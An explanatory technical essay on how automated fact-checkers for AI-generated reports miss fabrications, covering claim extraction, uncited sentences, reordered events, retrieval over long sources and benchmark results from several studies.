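Extracted claims need context because without it they can match the wrong evidence. Suppose a generator wrote "The West recovered well from the move, and sales rose." If the extractor lists only "Sales rose", the checker will compare it with total sales, which rose from 240 to 250, and accept it even though sales in the West fell.

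It isn't obvious where the splitting should stop. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which can be split into one claim per state, then into smaller claims such as "California has implemented a ban" and eventually "California exists". They cite earlier studies in which finer splitting did not consistently improve fact-checking. Under a zero-tolerance rule, finer splitting also adds chances of a false alarm, because each extra claim could be wrongly flagged.

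### How much goes missing

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three people labelled the sentences, and 63 percent of the final sample contained a factual claim. The researchers had GPT-4o split each sentence into pieces of information and judge whether the extracted claims covered them.

| Method | Factual sentences that yielded a claim | Verifiable information covered | Extracted claims that the text implies |
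|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.9% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| DnD | 99.6% | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 87.4% | 96.6% |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 56.1% | 99.2% |

Claimify had the highest overall accuracy, at 91.8 percent for sentences and 87.9 percent for pieces of information. DnD and SAFE rarely skip any sentence, so they miss few factual ones but also extract claims from nearly all the opinions and questions.

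Coverage matters most for catching fabrications, and DnD has better coverage than Claimify. But about one in nine of DnD's claims did not follow from the text, so a checker would spend time judging statements that the extractor had made up. Even at Claimify's rate of 1 percent, a checker that flagged all such claims would fail about a third of faithful 40-claim documents for that reason alone.

Published catch rates usually leave out the loss from extraction, because benchmarks such as LLM-AggreFact give the checker ready-made claims. The catch rate for a whole text is roughly

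catch rate for the text = share of fabrications extracted × catch rate on extracted claims

GauntletScore caught 77 percent of the unsupported claims it was given. If it received its claims from Claimify, and Claimify missed fabrications as often as other content, the two together would catch about two-thirds of unsupported claims. On the same assumption, GauntletScore and VeriScore would catch about 43 percent. Even a judge that never erred would miss the fabrications that Claimify left off its list. If 2 percent of the claims in 40-claim documents are unsupported, as in the earlier calculations, about 10 percent of the documents that judge accepted would contain a fabrication.

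The 87.6 percent figure may be somewhat too high. GPT-4o did both the extraction and the scoring, although the researchers reviewed 80 sentences and agreed with 97 percent of its coverage labels. They also excluded the 19 percent of sentences where the model and the human annotators disagreed about whether there was anything verifiable, and those are probably harder than average. More importantly, they measured coverage of ordinary content. Extractors may miss fabrications more often, because they tend to drop content in some of the same places where generators tend to invent it.

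### What falls between the claims

The "after" in the sales commentary is the simplest case. An extractor that splits the sentence at that word gets two claims, and the table and memo support both, but the list omits the invented sequence. "Therefore", "despite" and "which led to" also express claims that can be lost in this way. If the link runs between sentences, as in "The office moved in March. Sales therefore fell", an extractor that works one sentence at a time will list only the fall unless it attaches the first sentence to the second.

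An extractor can also leave out comparisons. For example, a generated report might say, "With sales of 120, the North outsold the South, at 80, and the West, at 50, combined." If the three figures are correct, an extractor that lists only those figures will produce three supported claims. It will miss the comparison, which is false because the South and the West sold 130 combined.

General statements at the end of a report often depend on pages of earlier text. A closing sentence such as "These setbacks cost the company its lead" is unclear unless the reader knows which setbacks it refers to. An extractor that is given only a few preceding sentences may be unable to identify them, and Claimify would then discard the sentence as ambiguous. Metropolitansky and Larson mention a similar problem with long lists. An item such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be advice or a report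 of something a company did, and the sentence that clarifies this may be too far above the item to be included in the extractor's context.

In another of the paper's examples, a sentence says John stressed the support executives had given him, and ends with "highlighting the importance of mentorship". John may have spoken about mentorship, or the writer may have added that thought. Claimify treats the second reading as an unverifiable interpretation, which is reasonable for checking facts about the world. But when the source is an interview transcript, the phrase about mentorship needs checking, because a reader may well take it as something John said.

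**Statements of absence** are sometimes excluded on purpose. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates pairs of conversations about a document, plants one flaw in one of them, and has a model confirm that the document supports everything else. The prompt tells the model not to extract claims such as "X is not Y" or "X doesn't mention Z" unless the document directly contradicts them, because absence can't be verified one claim at a time. This rule prevents many doubtful rejections in a benchmark, but in a hospital it would let through "The patient has no known allergies" when the record never mentions allergies.

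The prompt also sets a target of one to five claims per turn of the conversation. The assistant's turns are only two to five sentences long, but text that short can contain more than five claims. The sales commentary has eight in three sentences.

### Sentences without a citation

Many checkers of research reports compare each cited statement with its source, so they never check sentences without a citation.

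*Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the web, writes a technical report, and then revises or deletes claims that the cited references don't support. Across 27 reports, the references supported 94.64 percent of claims in paragraphs that had citations, but only 73.79 percent of all claims. The difference implies that about 22 percent of the claims were in paragraphs without any citation. The material Wyvern collected may have supported some of those claims, but the score doesn't measure how many.

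Wyvern's revision step raised both figures, which had been 84.34 percent for cited paragraphs and 60.92 percent overall, but the gap between them narrowed only from 23 points to 21. Someone who saw only the figure for cited paragraphs would think the problem was nearly solved.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, criticize other benchmarks for leaving uncited claims unexamined. Their checker divides a report into segments, extracts both cited and uncited statements from each one, and searches the web for evidence. It then labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. In 900 reports from nine commercial systems, Manus had the highest share of statements labelled right, at 82.3 percent.

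This solves only part of the problem. The checker looks for statements that involve things like numbers, events, dates, places and people, so it could still miss an invented cause that includes none of these. Because it compares statements with the web, it will also accept a true statement that the generator's sources don't contain.

Claims with citations can also be unsupported. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou et al., 2026) tested reports on company shares written by research agents from OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and xAI, all built on older models. GPT-5 extracted the claims and their citations, and other models compared each claim with the cited page. According to the paper, 10 to 20 percent of claims could not be verified from their citations. In one case, an agent wrote that a British regulator had closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the government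 page it cited gives the date as 3 November.

The paper's own tables show a wider range. The agents wrote each report in the style of one of two research firms, and the share of claims without verified support was as follows:

| Agent | First firm's style | Second firm's style |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14% | 17% |
| Perplexity | 24% | 19% |
| Gemini | 30% | 55% |
| Grok | 47% | 59% |

Six of the eight combinations fall within the 10 to 20 percent range when only citations whose source did not contain the claim are counted. The higher totals also include citations that were too general, led to changing content or could not be opened. These account for 43 of Gemini's 55 percentage points.

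GPT-5 extracted an average of between 19 and 30 claims per report, and 23 from OpenAI's reports in the first style. But the first page of a sample report by OpenAI's agent, which covers little more than the first of twelve sections, has citations numbered up to 15. This is only one sample, but it suggests that the extractor listed only part of what the reports asserted, and that the error rates cover only that part.

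### A false story made of true events

A text can also mislead when every event in it is real. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example. In the true version, Amy's partner Mike is violent, she leaves him, and she later goes out with another man. In the false version, the same events are reordered so that her evening with the other man seems to provoke the violence.

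The MontageLie benchmark tests whether checkers notice this. It is based on 1,303 pairs of a long source and its summary. The sources are television transcripts and literary texts, averaging about 4,200 words. GPT-4o mini turned each summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list by a chosen amount. The model then wrote a new summary from the shuffled list, one event at a time, and was told that each event happened after the ones before it.

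The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. At the easiest level, 80 to 90 percent of pairs were reversed, and at the hardest, 5 to 15 percent. Two annotators reviewed 200 of the false summaries and found that at least 96 percent at each level had changed the meaning, and that at least 98 percent had kept the events intact.

The researchers scored checkers by AUC, here the chance that a true summary outscores a false one, so guessing gets 50 percent.

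| Checker | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o mini | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, whole text at once | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |

The first and last rows use the same model, so most of the 14-point difference between them probably comes from dividing the text into atomic facts. FActScore did no better than chance because it gave both kinds of summary high scores. Those scores were correct by its method, since each fact was true.

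The low score for whole-text reading is much weaker evidence about today's checkers. Apart from GPT-4o mini, the researchers tested only open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and all of them are now old. Larger models did better within each family, so a current frontier model would probably beat 64 percent by a wide margin. A better model wouldn't help FActScore in the same way, because dividing the text into claims removes the order of events before the model makes its judgement.

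Strictly speaking, not every claim in these summaries is true. Each summary states or implies an order of events, and the source contradicts the claim that "the violence came after the outing." But dividing the summaries into atomic facts leaves this claim out.

Checking one claim at a time can also miss contradictions between distant parts of a text. In one of the bank reports tested for Deep FinResearch Bench, an agent assumed that revenue would grow by 8 percent a year, while the revenue table in another section implied just under 10 percent. A checker that takes each claim separately would have no reason to compare the two figures. Both are forecasts, so there may be no source that shows which is right, but a careful reader would trust neither.

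### Scoring a checker on what it leaves out

Testers who give a checker a finished list of claims can't learn which claims it would omit when dividing a text itself. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues instead gave checkers a whole answer and compared the results with a reference list of claims and labels. They reported an extraction score, which falls when the checker omits claims from the reference list or adds claims that aren't on it. They also reported the false support rate, which is the share of unsupported claims that the checker calls supported, or one minus the catch rate.

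Their own checker, EAVer, is a small model trained to manage the entire job. It groups claims about the same person or thing, judges the groups it is confident about directly, and searches the web for the others. These are some of the results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of 6,954 claims with human labels:

| Checker | Extraction score (F1) | Unsupported claims called supported |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, no search | 71.8% | 89.7% |
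| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 65.3% | 42.1% |
| FActScore | 31.0% | 47.4% |
| VeriFastScore | 46.1% | 36.3% |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 74.2% | 35.9% |

The untrained model accepted nine out of ten unsupported claims. Training cut that rate by more than half, but the trained model, EAVer, still accepted more than a third. These checkers relied on web searches or their own memory, so the rates don't apply to a checker that is given fixed source data, although the scoring method does.

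The false support rate leaves out unsupported claims that the checker never extracted, because it counts only extracted claims that match an entry on the reference list. A missed claim lowers the extraction score but doesn't count as accepted, although in practice it gets through. If EAVer extracted 74 percent of the unsupported claims, it would miss or wrongly accept about 52 percent of them instead of 36. This is a rough estimate, because the extraction score reflects both omissions and surplus claims. The researchers attribute the low scores of older methods mainly to surplus claims.

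The matching is also crude. A program pairs claims whose wording is at least 50 percent similar, so it can match "Sales rose in the West" with "Sales fell in the West", and it may fail to match a good paraphrase. If the people who wrote the reference list missed a claim conveyed by the word "after", the checker is not penalized for missing it too.

### Fabrication towards the end of a text

If fabrications are not spread evenly through a text, it matters more which parts are missed when the text is divided into claims. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that unsupported content in summaries of long documents tends to concentrate towards the end. Faithfulness dropped significantly there in long summaries, such as those of 800 words.

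Models that describe images show a similar pattern. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) recorded the relative position of each object that three models mentioned when describing 500 photographs. The models invented objects markedly more often later in the description. Experiments that changed the image or the preceding text suggested that the underlying cause may be context, and not length alone. That is also plausible for text based on written sources, since a generator builds each sentence on the ones it has already written, including any that were wrong. But the models were small and are now old, and describing a photograph differs from summarizing a report.

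Another possible explanation for the pattern in summaries is that writers tend to draw conclusions at the end of a text, and conclusions are harder to support than individual facts. Whatever the cause, if fabrications are three times as common in the second half of a report as in the first, a reviewer who stops halfway through has seen only a quarter of them. Spot checks should cover the last pages at least as thoroughly as the opening. An extractor with a limit on its number of claims should apply that limit to each paragraph, so that it doesn't reach the limit before the end of the text.

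### Accounting for every sentence

The first remedy is for the system to record, for each sentence, either the claims it extracted or the reason there are none. Claimify does this with labels such as "No verifiable claims" and "Cannot be disambiguated", so a reviewer can see what it left out.

Based on its test results, Claimify would extract nothing from about 37 of every 100 sentences, and about 4 of those 37 would contain a factual claim. A person or a second model could read all 37 fairly quickly. Under a zero-tolerance rule, any sentence the extractor found ambiguous should go to that reader automatically, because a statement that couldn't be interpreted hasn't been checked.

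This finds sentences that the extractor skipped, but not information it dropped from sentences it used. Claimify skipped 6 percent of factual sentences and missed 12 percent of verifiable information, so perhaps half of the missing information was in sentences that had yielded at least one claim. A system can find such gaps by listing every piece of information in a sentence and then looking for pieces that no claim covers. Metropolitansky and Larson designed this procedure for their evaluation and used it only to score extractors, so its value as a routine safeguard is untested. The list would need to include connecting words, or the invented "after" would be missed again.

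### Checking paragraphs and the order of events

A checker can also judge related claims together. When Zheng, Zheng and colleagues removed the grouping step from EAVer, its false support rate rose from 35.9 to 39.4 percent. The effect is modest, and grouping by subject isn't quite the same as reading a paragraph. Still, a paragraph-level check can test whether the source supports the connections between sentences, which a claim-level check can't do.

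For the order of events, Zheng, Lapata and Pan propose a method called DoveScore. It separates events from descriptive facts, verifies each one, and then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source:

DoveScore = α × (share of events correct) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions correct)

Here α is the share of all facts that are events, and the order score is one minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. On MontageLie, using GPT-4o mini, the method averaged 65.3 percent and FActScore averaged 50.5. The method recovered what was lost by dividing the text into claims, but it scored only about a point higher than having the model read the whole text.

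On the hardest summaries, DoveScore reached only 57.9 percent, partly because of its formula. Take a text with four events and four descriptions, all correct, in which one of the six pairs of events is reversed. Its score is 0.5 × 5/6 + 0.5, or about 0.92. A faithful text scores lower, at 0.88, if the checker wrongly rejects a single fact. A gate should therefore flag every reversed pair instead of averaging order into the overall score. It should first check again that the text really implies that order, since a flashback can legitimately present events out of sequence.

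### Reading the document once as a whole

The last remedy is to have a person or model read the complete text, identify what it would lead a reader to believe, and check whether the source supports that. In the sales example, a reader might believe that the move hurt the West but customers love the new product. Nothing in the table or the memo supports either claim.

Whole-text reading can't replace the claim-by-claim check, since the judges that Jacovi and colleagues tested missed most ungrounded responses when they gave each response a single verdict. The MontageLie results favor whole-text reading because the errors there appear only across sentences. Each method catches errors the other misses, so checking important documents requires both.

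Questions to the reader should be narrow, because "Is this report accurate?" is likely to get a yes. It is probably better to ask for a list of every causal claim, comparison and overall conclusion that the text states or suggests, and to add these to the claims that need a supporting passage. No study here has tested this. In Deep FinResearch Bench, GPT-5 agreed with experts on 80 percent of paired comparisons on qualities such as coherence and depth of analysis, which is some evidence that a strong model can judge whole reports roughly as experts do. But Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on only 31 percent, and the comparisons did not cover fabrication.

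To find out whether these methods work on their own documents, testers should plant fabrications in the finished text, not in the list of claims. Some should change a single word, such as replacing "and" with "because". Others should go in uncited sentences, statements that something is absent, and the final paragraphs. The share flagged measures the extractor and the judge together. For each fabrication missed, the extractor's list shows whether the extractor left it out or the judge failed to flag it.

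## Unsupported statements missed when the source is long

Even with a complete list of claims, a checker can only find support in the parts of the source it reads. Some checkers read very little at a time, such as AlignScore, which works on pieces of about 350 tokens, or roughly half a page. A patient's record or a company's archive can be thousands of pages long, so the usual solution is to search the source for the passages most likely to matter and ignore the rest.

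### Searching for the right passage

Passage retrieval has five steps:

1. Cut the source into passages.
2. Convert the claim and every passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. Keep the K passages whose embeddings are closest to the claim's.
4. Judge the claim against each of these passages separately.
5. Keep the highest score.

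As a formula:

score(s) = max over k = 1, …, K of M(s, dₖ)

Here, s is the claim, dₖ is one of the K passages, and M is the checker's score for how well that passage supports the claim. Keeping the highest score makes sense because one passage is enough to support the claim. An average would penalize a true claim for every retrieved passage about something else.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a typical system. It cuts documents into 15-sentence passages, discards those with little similarity to the claim, and has a second model pick the best five. A small entailment model accepts the claim if it is more than 99 percent confident that a passage supports the claim, and a larger model decides the remaining cases. According to the paper, comparing each claim with every full document would take too much computation and be sensitive to noise.

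### What the highest score gets wrong

Suppose the memo in the sales example is one of several thousand in an archive, and a report says that "the West office has moved twice in three years". One memo records the move in March and another records a move two years earlier. The claim needs both memos to support it, so every passage gets a low score and the checker raises a false alarm. A larger K doesn't help if the checker judges each passage separately. Putting all the retrieved passages into one prompt can prevent the false alarm, provided the search found both memos.

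The opposite error is to accept a claim because of a passage about a similar case. Suppose the report says the West office moved because its lease ended, and the archive has a memo headed "South office" containing the sentence "The office moved in March because its lease had ended". The search will rank this sentence very high. If the sentence was separated from its heading when the archive was split into passages, even a perfect judge would accept the claim, because nothing in the passage shows that it is about a different office. Attaching the document's title, date and section heading to every passage prevents many of these errors.

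The formula also ignores contradictions. If a February memo says the West office will move in March and a later memo postpones the move to May, the claim "The West office moved in March" still scores high because the February memo supports it, and the later memo can't lower the score. It is safer to send a claim to a more capable checker whenever one passage supports it and another contradicts it.

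If K is too small, the search may miss the passage that supports a claim, but raising K gives the judge more chances to accept an unsupported claim. If the judge has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting a claim on each passage, it will accept the claim 23 percent of the time with five passages and 64 percent of the time with twenty. The real increase should be slower, because lower-ranked passages are usually less relevant and so less misleading.

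Retrieval is also a poor way to check statements that something is absent, because the search may have missed a passage that mentions it.

### Scores that change when the meaning doesn't

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested how stable retrieval-based scores are. It applied six automatic metrics, including AlignScore and MiniCheck, to summaries of science-fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and computer science papers. GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways intended to keep it accurate: paraphrasing, simplifying, swapping in synonyms, reducing the vocabulary, shortening, adding an unrelated sentence from the source, and replacing statements with equivalent negations (such as "sales did not fall" for "sales rose or stayed level").

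A good checker should give the edited summaries about the same score as the originals, but all six metrics' scores changed to some degree. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply on legal summaries after paraphrasing, shortening or negation. UniEval handled negations badly in all three datasets. MiniCheck's scores barely changed except on negations, mostly in legal texts.

Scores also depended on how much context surrounded each retrieved sentence. On the legal summaries, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 with the retrieved sentence alone to 0.64 with two sentences added on either side. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag very different numbers of sentences at different passage sizes, so anyone who changes the size has to reset the threshold. On the expert-written summaries of science-fiction stories, MiniCheck averaged only 0.19 even with the wider context. At a threshold of 0.5, it would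 have flagged most of the sentences, although the experts are unlikely to have fabricated that many.

Mujahid and colleagues also averaged each claim's similarity to every sentence in the source. In the stories and legal judgments, claims that resembled many parts of the source got lower scores. The researchers interpret this as a loss of reliability, since no single passage contains all the evidence for a general claim. That explanation fits the false alarm about the two office moves. But general claims may also be unsupported more often, so some of the low scores may be correct. The study had no human labels to check this. The pattern reversed in the computer science papers, perhaps because several papers made the same point.

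A test that uses only edits that preserve meaning can't measure how many fabrications a checker misses. A program that gave every summary a perfect score would be stable under all seven edits and catch nothing. MiniCheck's stability therefore suggests that changes in wording cause few false alarms, but it isn't evidence of how many fabrications MiniCheck catches. Measuring that requires edits that change the meaning, and labels identifying them.

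### Evidence cut short by the checking program

A checker can also find the right passage and then lose part of it. This happened in a May 2026 comparison that *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) later corrected. Two systems answered 13 questions about 24 research papers. One retrieved passages from the papers, and the other browsed a wiki that a model had compiled from them. Claude Opus 4.7 split the answers into claims, and GPT-5.4 compared each cited claim with the passages cited for it.

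The checking script cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters. Passages from the papers averaged about 2,500 characters and wiki excerpts about 430, so the cut affected 128 of the retrieval system's 132 cited claims and none of the wiki's 241. To separate the effect of the cut from random variation, Cochran reran the check with the cut and then with full passages.

| Run | Retrieval: supported | Retrieval: unsupported | Wiki: supported | Wiki: unsupported |
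|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 18.9% | 34.1% | 40.2% | 6.2% |
| Repeat, passages still cut | 22.7% | 36.4% | 41.5% | 7.1% |
| Full passages | 53.8% | 12.1% | 41.5% | 7.1% |

(The other claims were partly supported or contradicted. The cut never affected the wiki's passages, so its repeat run counts for both rows.)

In the first run, the wiki's citations looked about twice as good as the retrieval system's, and Cochran proposed an explanation for how compiling a wiki might cause this. With full passages, the retrieval system had the higher share of supported claims, and he withdrew the explanation.

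The fault was discovered when two annotators checked 100 of the claims. They agreed with each other on 94, but the checker's first run agreed with one of them on only 54 and with the other on only 50. After the correction, agreement rose to 69 and 65, still below the 70 percent minimum that Cochran had set in advance. In this sample, the corrected checker caught all of the roughly 20 claims that each annotator rejected, but it also flagged about 40 percent of the claims that each accepted. By the annotators' labels, 78 percent of the retrieval system's claims were supported, as were 78 or 86 percent of the wiki's, depending on the annotator, so neither system was clearly better.

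Repeating the check on unchanged inputs altered 14 percent of the verdicts for the retrieval system and 10 percent for the wiki. Most of these changes cancelled out, and no overall rate moved by more than four points. The check is therefore stable enough for comparing systems, but the variation is a problem for a zero-tolerance rule because one changed verdict can decide whether a document passes. Rerunning the checker on a rejected document until it passes weakens the gate, just as rewriting the text until it passes does. Users should decide beforehand how many times to run the checker and how to combine the results.

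Repeating the check would not have exposed the fault, because the checker made much the same mistakes every time it saw the same shortened evidence. The fault is easy to find by logging how many characters of each passage the checker received and how many the passage contains. Testers can also include a few claims supported only by the last sentence of a long passage and see whether the checker flags them.

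Commercial services also limit how much text they can check at once. In 2024, Microsoft's checking service on its Azure cloud accepted up to 55,000 characters of sources (about 9,000 words) and 7,500 characters of generated text per request, according to its documentation, *Groundedness detection*. Checking a claim against a whole novel would therefore take around ten requests. A version of the page from May 2026 gives no figures and refers users to a separate list of limits, which vary by mode.

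Anything over the 2024 limits was supposed to produce an error, which is much safer than silently dropping the excess. But a user, J C (2025), reported in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy* that a preview version of the service gave the expected verdict at 750 characters, gave a wrong one at 751, and returned an error only above 7,500. This is a single report, but anyone can repeat the test by sending a text with a known fabrication at several lengths.

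### Tracing a claim back through the drafts

Generators also have trouble with long sources, so many systems write in several steps, such as summarizing each chapter of a book and then summarizing the summaries. Each step can add an error that the next one repeats. It is tempting to check claims against the intermediate texts because they are short and easy to search, but a claim can agree with a chapter summary and have no basis in the chapter. Cochran's check had this gap because it compared the wiki system's claims with the wiki and not with the original papers.

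Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, use the intermediate texts without trusting them. Their method starts at the end of the process and works backwards:

1. Take one claim from the final text and collect the texts that went into the last writing step.
2. Number the sentences in these texts and have a model list the ones that bear on the claim. A program discards any number that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent evidence.
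3. Have the model decide whether this evidence fully supports the claim.
4. If it does, move back to the inputs of the texts that supplied the evidence. If it doesn't, move back to the inputs of all the texts just checked, in case the model overlooked something.
5. Stop at the original source, or after a set number of negative verdicts in a row.

A trail of sentences links each claim that passes to the source. If a claim fails, the last step at which it still had support shows where the error probably entered.

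*VeriTrail*, Microsoft's article about the method, gives an example involving answers written from a large set of news stories. The final answer stated that problems with repairing electric-car batteries contribute to weak car sales in China. The draft behind it stated only that problems with battery disposal and repair "may also contribute" to weak sales, in a sentence that did not mention China. A text one step earlier described the same problems as an influence on China's electric-car market but did not mention weak sales. The method rejected the claim at both steps and traced the error to the final answer. A search for similar passages could easily have accepted the claim, because every part of it appears somewhere.

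### Results on whole books

Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on summaries of 22 books, which averaged 118,000 tokens each, and on answers drawn from 1,479 news articles. The book test builds on FABLES, a 2024 study in which Kim and colleagues collected human judgements on 3,158 claims from book summaries. Those judgements cost $5,200, or about $1.65 per claim. Not all the intermediate texts from FABLES had been kept, so Metropolitansky and Larson generated new summaries. About half of the 734 new claims restated something already judged faithful in FABLES, and Metropolitansky and Larson labelled the rest by hand.

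| Checker | Books: supported claims kept | Books: unsupported claims caught | News: supported claims kept | News: unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops after one negative verdict | 82.8% | 86.5% | 76.2% | 89.8% |
| VeriTrail, stops after three | 96.4% | 70.8% | 96.7% | 55.9% |
| Retrieval, 15 passages read together | 83.3% | 69.8% | 90.5% | 57.5% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 77.7% | 60.4% | 95.4% | 43.3% |
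| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole source | 90.3% | 31.2% | 45.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, whole source | 98.7% | 17.7% | 93.8% | 29.1% |

VeriTrail and retrieval both used GPT-4o with the same instructions for the verdict, so the difference in their results comes from how they gathered evidence. A summary of a book brings together facts from distant chapters, which probably helps VeriTrail find support that is scattered through the book. When VeriTrail required three negative verdicts before flagging a claim, it caught about as many unsupported claims as retrieval and raised far fewer false alarms.

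The book summaries averaged about 33 claims. If the checker's errors were independent, a rule that rejects any summary with a flagged claim would pass a faithful summary 0.2 percent of the time with the stricter setting and 30 percent with the more lenient one. Neither setting is practical unless a second reader checks the flagged claims. The catch rates for books are also imprecise because, judging by the percentages, only 96 of the claims were unsupported.

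VeriTrail needs every intermediate text, so it can't check a finished document from someone else. With GPT-4o, it cost $0.90 to $1.20 per claim on the books, not far below the cost of human annotation. A version using Gemini 2.5 Flash cost $0.09 per claim and still beat the other methods.

### Giving the checker the whole source

The last two rows of the table suggest that retrieval is still necessary, even though many current models can read an entire book at once. GPT-4.1 mini read every book in full and caught fewer than one in five unsupported claims. However, both models in those rows are old.

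*LongNovel* (2026) has newer measurements. Its test set contains 600 summaries of Chinese novels and English book chapters, with sources of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of the summaries are faulty. Some of the faults arose naturally when models wrote summaries, and others came from models instructed to alter human-written ones. Each checker read the source and the summary together and gave one score for the whole summary. These are the balanced accuracies, where guessing gets 50 percent:

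| Checker | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |

*LongNovel* concludes that performance declines as sources get longer. That is true of the first two models, but DeepSeek-v4-flash shows no decline. GPT-5.2's drop at the end could be chance, because the two longest settings have only 100 summaries each, which leaves the scores uncertain by 7 to 9 points either way. For the best model here, source length no longer seems to be the main difficulty, at least up to the length of a novel.

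The published scores imply that at 100,000 tokens DeepSeek-v4-flash still missed 8 or 9 of the 50 faulty summaries and wrongly rejected 8 or 9 of the 50 good ones. It only had to detect that something was wrong with a summary, and some of the faulty summaries contained several errors. The test also tolerated some inconsistency, since a summary counted as good if it scored at least 3 out of 5 for consistency with the source. Stronger models have come out since and may do better. The labels also limit how far the results can be trusted, because people reviewed only 204 of the 600 summaries and models supplied many of the original judgements.

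GPT-5.2 identified 83 percent of the wrong numbers but only 36 percent of the events in the wrong order. Invented causes were also among the hardest errors to find. So a checker that reads the whole source can still miss the "after" in the sales commentary. Most models did better when the summary came after the source in the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's score at 100,000 tokens from 67 to 75 percent but lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 67 to 61.

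Training helped more than prompting. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 48 percent at 100,000 tokens before training and 76 percent afterwards, though its training examples were no longer than about 32,000 tokens. The training errors were made in the same way as the test errors, so the improvement might be smaller on real reports.

*LongNovel* also compared whole-source reading with a form of retrieval. A program split each summary into pieces of about 75 characters, matched each piece to a stretch of the novel, and rejected the summary if any piece failed. With this method, GPT-5.2 rose slightly, from 81 to 83 percent at 64,000 tokens, but DeepSeek-v3 fell from 68 to 51 percent, no better than guessing. DeepSeek-v3 probably fell because it makes more errors per piece, and each additional piece is another chance for a false alarm to reject the whole summary. The retrieval was mild,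 though, since the checker still received more than half of the novel at a time.

Long context windows therefore solve the problem of cutting, since the headings, scattered evidence and later corrections are all in view, though the model can still miss them. The source may also be too long for the window. GPT-4.1 mini could take in only about 80 percent of the 1,479 news articles, so any claim based on the other 20 percent would have looked unsupported. Reading the whole source for every claim is also expensive. On the news articles, Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $3.37 per claim, or about $135 for a document with 40 claims, compared with 4 cents per claim for retrieval with GPT-4o. Prices have changed since, but whole-source reading still processes far more text per claim.

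### Combining short passages with the whole source

A checker can spot a local contradiction more easily in a short passage, but it needs longer passages to keep scattered evidence together. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore splits the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives 31 overlapping views. When the support for a statement is scattered, at least one view should contain all of it. But if a checker simply kept the highest of the 31 scores, a fabrication would have 31 chances to pass, so how the checker combines the scores matters as much as how it splits the source.

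Another approach is to check claims twice. The method in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) first compares every claim with short overlapping passages, then judges it again against the full text, using the first result as guidance. The retrieval system in *LongNovel* went back to the full text only for pieces that had failed the first check. This can remove false alarms, but it can't catch a fabrication that passed because of a misleading passage. If checking every claim against the full text is impractical, the first to recheck are those of a serious type and those that rest on a single passage.

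The question-based scores from Nguyen and colleagues are another option, since they were tested on documents of up to 27,000 words. On the long-document dataset where they did best, the consistency scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings. Using several models may also help on longer texts. Hobbs and Hinson report that GauntletScore's biggest gain over its own decision models, more than nine points, came on full-length news articles.

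Testing any of these designs requires long documents, because a checker that works on a two-page memo may fail on an archive. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) describes a benchmark with fabrications planted in half of the responses, which were written from documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. Testers with their own archive can target weaknesses in retrieval by checking whether the checker flags a planted claim that is true of the South office but not of the West, and one that a later memo overturned. They should also test whether it accepts supported claims whose evidence lies in two distant memos.
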